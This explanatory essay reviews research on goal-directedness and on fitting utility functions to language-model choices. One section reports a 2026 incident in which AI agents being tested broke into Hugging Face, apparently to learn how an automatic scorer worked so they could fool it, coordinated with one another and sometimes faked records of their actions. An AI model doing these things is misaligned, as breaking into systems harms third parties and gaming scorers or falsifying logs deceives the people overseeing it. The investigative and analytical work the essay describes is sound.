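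A related problem arises when a system wants one thing for the sake of another. Suppose the mouse wants cheese only because it wants to be full, and its movements can affect how full it is only through the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the mouse's score for cheese must then be at least as high as its score for being full. So a high score for cheese doesn't show that the mouse wants cheese for its own sake.

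The score is also hard to calculate for large systems, and it applies only to situations in which researchers have observed the system. Soon afterwards, Xu and Rivera proposed a simpler measure in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They check whether a policy is close to optimal for many reward functions that give a reward in only a few situations. This also excludes the twitching robot's utility function, which gives a reward at every step. Like MacDermott and colleagues, they tested their measure in small artificial environments.

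### Why did the agents break in?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI reported soon afterwards that the agents had done it to steal solutions to the tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, then sent investigators to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says instead that the agents' main motive was to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

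An agent with either goal might have broken in and downloaded private data, so the break-in alone couldn't settle the question. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Many agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible, in which case there was no proper solution to steal. They had already worked out how to produce the answer that a successful attempt would have given, but they held it back because they believed the scorer would check how they had got it. They therefore had a use for information about the scorer, but not for another copy of the answer.

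They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so they could have passed just by submitting the answer. An observer who knew this, but knew nothing about the agents except that they wanted to pass, would have predicted that they would submit the answer and stop. Like Sam's spoonful of wasabi, their behaviour makes sense only given a false belief, which the investigators learned about from the transcripts.

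The agents' later behaviour is some evidence too. One of the main organisers hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the tasks themselves. It seemed to lose interest in the break-in after other agents reported finding no connection. An agent that wanted stolen solutions would have had less reason to stop. But the organiser's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may only have run out of budget.

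It is less clear whether each agent was trying to pass its own task or to help the group. Some ran experiments that risked ruining their own chances to get information for the others. For some of them this was little sacrifice, because they believed that the scorer would fail them anyway. METR found that agents joined the break-in partly because they thought the research would be useful and partly from a general inclination to help their "peers". A researcher suggested that this inclination might come from training in which agents had to work together. However, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on an online forum, includes the reasoning of one agent that judged another agent's actions to be malicious and took no part.

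The written reasoning is better evidence of motive than the break-in alone, but an agent's account of its reasons may be incomplete or wrong. There was also too much reasoning for a few people to read, so the investigators had an AI model read most of it. They found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the records of some actions, though the cases the investigators found were all small tests.

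OpenAI had deactivated the model behind most of the agents, so the investigators couldn't run new tests on it. Otherwise they could have told some agents exactly how the scorer worked and given others only the solutions. If METR is right about the main motive, agents that knew how the scorer worked should have had much less reason to break in, while those given the solutions should still have wanted to learn about the scorer.

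## Utility functions fitted to the choices of language models

Researchers can put thousands of questions to most language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, although METR's investigators couldn't run new tests on the model behind most of OpenAI's agents. Typically, researchers describe two outcomes, ask the model which one it prefers, and then look for a utility function that fits the answers. They could do the same with Ruth and every pair of fruits at the kiosk, except that a language model may answer the same question differently each time, so the fitting has to allow for noise.

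### From answers to utilities

Researchers mostly use one of two formulas. The older one comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who supposed in 1927 that an option's utility varies a little each time someone considers it, following a bell curve. She picks whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. If the utilities of A and B have means u(A) and u(B) and standard deviations σ(A) and σ(B), then

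P(A over B) = Φ([u(A) − u(B)] / √[σ(A)² + σ(B)²]),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The Bradley-Terry formula is simpler:

P(A over B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B)).

This is the noisy-rational formula for two options, with noise set to 1. In either case, the researchers search for the utilities that make the observed answers most probable.

Suppose a model chooses writing a poem over sorting a list 75% of the time, and sorting a list over filling in a form 75% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the odds multiply, so 3 to 1 and 3 to 1 make 9 to 1, and the model should choose the poem over the form 90% of the time. Thurstone's formula gives 91% if the three options have equal standard deviations. If the standard deviations can differ, it allows anything from just over 75% to almost 100%. Neither formula can fit if the model chooses the poem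 over the form only 60% of the time. Both can therefore be tested, as long as the researchers ask each question often enough to measure the percentages.

### What a high accuracy leaves open

Researchers usually run a less demanding test. They fit the utilities to some of the comparisons, then count how often the model chose the option with the higher fitted utility in the rest. Random choices would score about 50%. The method that fits a utility function to any behaviour can't predict those remaining choices, because it requires knowing each choice in advance.

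In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted Thurstone's formula to the choices of seven models and got a mean held-out accuracy of 0.944. This does not establish that each model has a stable ranking, because a chooser with no consistent ranking could do even better. Suppose 150 options come in 50 groups of three. The chooser always takes the option from the higher group, but within each group she prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. A trader could use any group as a money pump. Whenever researchers hold back a comparison within a group, the other two lead them to predict the wrong answer. But only 150 of the 11,175 pairs are within a group, so their accuracy would still be about 0.987.

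Many of the comparisons may also be easy to predict. In three of Zhou and Ackerman's four sets of options, each option was a number of people or animals saved, such as 60 giant pandas. The fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with the number saved, so the rule "choose the bigger number" would have predicted many of the answers. That rule can't fully explain the accuracy, because it still averaged 0.921 for political policies, which had no numbers attached.

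Another check, closer to a test of transitivity, is to count preference cycles. But when answers are noisy, the number of cycles also depends on how strong the preferences are. If the model in the example compares the poem, the list and the form once each, its three answers will form a cycle 11% of the time, even though a utility function fits its choice probabilities perfectly. If the first two percentages were 95% instead of 75%, cycles would appear only 0.5% of the time. Answers chosen by coin toss would form a cycle 25% of the time. A model with weak preferences can look less coherent than one with strong preferences, even if the formula describes both equally well.

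### Picking whatever comes first

Language models often favour an option because of its position in the question. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, allowed for this by adding a term α to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(first over second) = e^(u(first) + α) / (e^(u(first) + α) + e^u(second)).

The position bias, α, is in Elo points, the scale chess players use, on which 400 points mean odds of 10 to 1. Llama 3.3 70B had an α of 964 when choosing between workplace tasks, so given two tasks it liked equally, it would pick the first about 257 times for every time it picked the second. Reasoning models, which write out reasoning before they answer, were less biased. Their bias on these tasks averaged 101 points, which means picking the favoured position 64% of the time between equally liked options. The other models averaged 417 points, or 92%.

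Zhou and Ackerman dealt with the problem by showing every pair in both orders. This keeps position from distorting the ranking, but it also hides contradictions. A model that always picks the first option will pick each option in a pair once, so the fit will treat it as indifferent between all of them. Estimating α has a similar effect. Either correction makes sense for someone who wants to know what the model would choose if position didn't matter. But a model that picks whichever of the poem and the list comes first has chosen inconsistently, unless it is indifferent between them or the order is part of the option. Ruth's apple with a leaf on its stem raised the same question about what counts as part of an option.

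### Shopping lists and kayaks

The first tests to attract much attention gave a model a budget to divide. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) told GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, to act as a human decision maker. In each of 25 tasks, it divided 100 points between two goods at different prices. The experiment had four versions, in which the goods were two risky investments, money now and money in a month, money for itself and for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. Chen and colleagues ran each version 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans.

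GPT-3.5 was more consistent with GARP than the people were. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Andrews (2026) reports that its average efficiency index was above 0.997 for all four pairs of goods. Chance can't explain this, because when Choi and colleagues simulated random choices on 25 budgets of this kind, every record violated GARP. Predictive success should therefore be very close to the share of runs without a violation. But a simple habit could explain the result, since a program that always spends 50 points on each good never violates GARP and would get nearly the highest possible predictive success.

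A change of wording reduced consistency more. In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues stated prices in the form "1 point = X units". When they switched to "Y points = 1 unit", GPT-3.5 became significantly less consistent, although the budgets were the same. It also became less consistent when it had to pick from 11 options on the budget line. GPT-3.5 may have misunderstood which options fit its budget, in which case the results reflect its arithmetic more than its preferences. But its high scores in the main experiment would then have depended on a wording that happened to suit it.

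In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, including some that their developers hadn't intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. This would give some support to the coherence argument that capable AI systems will come to look like utility maximisers. But Andrews notes that later tests found that much incoherence remained, so the strength of the finding is in dispute. The models also only stated their preferences, and their choices had no consequences.

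### Models that do the tasks they choose

Wang and colleagues made 20 models carry out their choices. In one experiment, a model chose between two questions and then answered the one it had picked. In another, it chose between two tasks from real occupations and started work. (Wang and colleagues cut it off after 300 tokens, or pieces of text, but it didn't know that they would.)

A third experiment gave models a choice between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. A model that based its choices only on length should choose the shorter version equally often for both kinds of task when their lengths match. Most models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, and the difference was generally larger in more capable models.

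The models also had strong preferences among questions. Wang and colleagues took essays that models had written when free to write anything, and worked out what questions the essays could have been answering. The essays were mostly contemplative. The models' favourite questions usually came from this set. They avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimated effect was 310 Elo points, so if two questions were otherwise similar, a model would choose the one without an unwelcome answer about six times out of seven.

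Economists pay people according to their choices so that a careless answer loses them money. Wang and colleagues say that having to do the task it chooses plays the same role for a model. This is true only if the model cares which task it does, which is part of what the experiment was meant to find out. The design does rule out models that say they prefer one task and then do the other.

As in the 2025 work, more capable models produced fewer cycles. The correlation between capability and the share of cycles was −0.67 for questions, and −0.60 without the six models that had the strongest position bias. For workplace tasks, the correlation was −0.25 without the seven most biased models, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues prefer to keep the biased models in, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is fair as a description of behaviour, but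 with those models included, much of the trend for workplace tasks may reflect more capable models being less affected by the order of the options.

The cycle test could easily detect random choice. The questions came in 20 sets of ten, and each model compared all 45 pairs within each set. Only about one in ten million of the possible ways to answer those 45 comparisons contains no cycle. However, models never compared questions from different sets, so the test could not detect cycles that ran across sets. A rule such as "pick the shorter question" would also produce no cycles.

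### Testing the axioms one at a time

In July 2026, Buchanan and Foster looked inside some of the models instead of relying on their answers, in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible token a score and picks one by the noisy-rational formula, with the scores as utilities and a setting called temperature as the amount of noise. Buchanan and Foster prove that someone would choose in exactly this way if her utility for each token were its score plus random noise.

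The proof is correct, but it holds whatever the scores are. A model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" would count as preferring Paris. Buchanan and Foster point out that the ranking within a single prompt is transitive by construction, so a test has to check whether rankings from different prompts agree. They asked 12 models, none of them using reasoning, to choose between investment portfolios with a one-letter answer. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measured its risk. The table gives the range of average scores, where 1 is perfect.

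| Condition | What the model has to do | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with one of the letters offered | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Treat two identical portfolios alike | 0.000–0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Favour a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Rank three portfolios without a cycle | 0.857–1.000 |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as one portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 for all |
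| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a worse third one appears | 0.122–0.920 |

The low scores for reflexivity are less serious than they look. Someone who always takes the left-hand apple of an identical pair is still maximising, because both are best options. She departs only from the formula, under which she would take each one half the time. Independence is also a stricter requirement than transitivity, since the odds between two options can change without their ranking changing. Still, some of the changes were large. A model would score 0.122 if the third portfolio changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15.

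The perfect monotonicity scores overstate how reliably the models choose the better portfolio, because Buchanan and Foster removed the position bias before calculating them. Suppose a model adds 3 to its score for whichever portfolio comes first and 1 to its score for the better portfolio. When the better portfolio comes first, it leads by 4 and the model chooses it 98% of the time. When it comes second, it trails by 2 and the model chooses it only 12% of the time. The correction takes half the difference between 4 and 2, which leaves the better portfolio ahead by 1, so the model gets a perfect monotonicity score of 1. Buchanan and Foster say that the bias has no economic cost because it affects choices only when the portfolios are identical. The corrected scores can't support this claim because they leave out the bias, which still affects the answers investors get when they delegate decisions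 to a model.

They then fitted a utility function,

V = expected return − β × (expected return² + standard deviation²),

in which a larger β means more aversion to risk. All 12 models were averse to risk, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. Suppose one portfolio returns 8% with a standard deviation of 20%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. A model with a β of 0.003 values them at 6.6 and 8.9 and should prefer the second. At 0.011 the values are 2.9 and 0.5, so it should prefer the first. The function therefore makes predictions that differ between models and could turn out to be wrong.

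Reasoning seems to help with such tests. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models questions about completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence (here the axiom of expected utility theory, which differs from the last row of the table). Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often. Tak and colleagues consider models without reasoning too inconsistent for economic experiments, a much harsher verdict than Buchanan and Foster's scores suggest. The two teams asked different questions and scored the answers differently, and removing position bias before scoring makes a biased model look more consistent.

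The better scores of reasoning models are harder to interpret. Offered a certain $5 or a 10% chance of $100, a reasoning model may work out that the gamble is worth $10 on average and take it. In more detailed tests, one small reasoning model followed this rule of choosing the higher average payoff almost exactly. Anyone who applies the rule correctly satisfies the axioms of expected utility, so satisfying them may show only that the model knows the rule and can do the arithmetic. When Tak and colleagues told the same model to feel mildly afraid, it stopped gambling altogether.

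### Do models work for what they prefer?

If a fitted utility function describes a goal, it should predict behaviour other than answers to questions about preferences. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by offering outcomes as prizes. They told each model that it was entering a competition to write an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese, and that a sponsor would pay for an outcome, such as saving 1,000 people from terminal illness, if its piece won. One prompt promised an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking, and another promised one from the bottom third. Three other models, which did not see the promises, then judged which piece was better.

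They also compared prompts that should affect quality for other reasons. The table leaves out ties.

| Comparison | How often the first piece won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Preferred outcome or money for a children's hospital | 48.6% |
| Request for special effort or no request | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class" or "You are skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

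Offering a model what it preferred made no detectable difference. The 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, and the judges called 54% of the pairs a tie, so there could still be a small effect. The win rate didn't rise steadily with the gap in utility. It was highest, at 57.3%, in the tenth of pairs with the widest gaps, but the highest of ten noisy figures is likely to be somewhat above average by luck.

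The results for special effort show that the models could write better and that the judges could detect the improvement. Zhou and Ackerman also let the models reason before writing, and the preferred outcomes still didn't improve the essays. They conclude that the fitted utilities are not desires that motivate the models, and that an alarming preference found in this way is not necessarily a safety concern.

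But perhaps the models didn't believe the promises. For a maximiser, the value of working harder is

(increase in the chance of winning) × (chance that the sponsor pays) × (utility of the outcome).

If the model thinks the sponsor will never pay, this is zero for every outcome, and the model's win rate should be 50% however much it cares about the outcomes. Most people would doubt that a well-written essay would save 1,000 lives. The pairwise questions don't raise this problem, because a model can say which of two outcomes it prefers without believing that either will happen. Zhou and Ackerman's checks on the size of the utilities, the room for improvement and the effect of reasoning don't address what the models believed.

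The models wrote worse when their success would supposedly cause harm, which is some evidence that they didn't completely disbelieve the sponsor. A model that ignored the sponsor should have written equally well whatever the outcome. However, Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and some models refused to write at all (the analysis leaves out these refusals). Training may have taught the models to respond badly to certain words, whether or not they expect anything to happen.

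The fitted utilities reflect more than a quirk of the questions used to find them. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Katarina Slama and colleagues found in 2026 that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Giving advice doesn't depend on a sponsor keeping a promise, so these findings fit both the idea that the utilities record how models judge outcomes rather than what they pursue, and the idea that models would pursue the outcomes if they thought they could get them.

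An experiment could separate these explanations by promising the model something that it can see the researchers deliver. Based on Wang and colleagues' results, the researchers could give the model a question of the kind it usually chooses if it writes a good essay, and a task it usually avoids if the essay is poor. If the win rate was still 50% after the researchers had kept their word for several rounds, disbelief would be an unlikely explanation.

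So far, Zhou and Ackerman have shown that three claims are not all true: that models pursue the outcomes they rank highly, that they believe the promises, and that they expect effort to help them win. They go too far when they conclude that the first is the false one. Their result is still a good reason not to assume that a model will work to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly.

### Training a model to pass

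In *Revealed Rationality* (written February 2026, revised August 2026), Andrews proposes using the axioms to train models as well as to test them. A program would generate choice problems, collect the model's answers and penalise any inconsistency, so no human would have to say which answers were right. Andrews suggests separate penalties for incoherent probabilities, budget choices that no utility function fits, and choices under uncertainty that no combination of beliefs and utilities fits.

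If a model assigns a 60% chance to rain and a 50% chance to no rain, a bettor can charge it 30p for a ticket that pays 50p if it rains, and 25p for one that pays 50p if it doesn't. The bettor collects 55p and pays out 50p whatever the weather, so the penalty is 0.05 for each pound of stakes. For budget choices, the penalty is 1 minus the efficiency index.

Afriat's theorem works in both directions, so choices that pass this test can't fail any other test of whether a utility function fits them. But the theorem doesn't determine which function that is, and Andrews accepts that it could be a terrible one. He therefore recommends the penalties only alongside other kinds of training.

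We also learn less from a pass if the developer trained the model for the test. A perfect record on hard budgets is surprising if nobody trained the model to satisfy GARP. But if the developer penalised every violation, it shows that the training worked on problems of that kind, and the model may just have learned to spend half its budget on each good. Andrews wants to use more goods and more budgets than Chen and colleagues did. The extra budgets matter because Crawford and Tian showed that adding goods alone makes the test easier to pass.

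A trained model can still fail tests that its training didn't cover. Andrews would describe the same problem in several ways and penalise a model whose answers depended on the wording, as GPT-3.5's did. Researchers could keep some wordings out of training for testing. They could also check whether a utility function fitted to a model's budgets predicts its choices between pairs of bundles. Andrews would test consistency only within a fixed role, such as a weather forecaster or a shopper, because he isn't sure that a model should be consistent across roles. A model that passes might therefore have a different utility function for each role.

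Developers can even choose a model's utility function. Buchanan and Foster trained a small Llama model to have a β of either 0.0001, which makes it almost indifferent to risk, or 0.0045. Its choices then closely matched each target. A utility function later fitted to this model would describe its choices accurately, but its β would be the one Buchanan and Foster had picked.

If developers adopt Andrews's proposal, it will be harder to test whether capable systems grow more coherent without anyone intending it. The trend that Mazeika's team reported would continue even if the coherence argument were wrong, because newer models would have been trained on the axioms. Training aimed at something other than coherence would provide better evidence. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Nikhil Chandak and colleagues, who rewarded a model for forecasting events correctly and found that its probabilities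 also became more consistent with one another.
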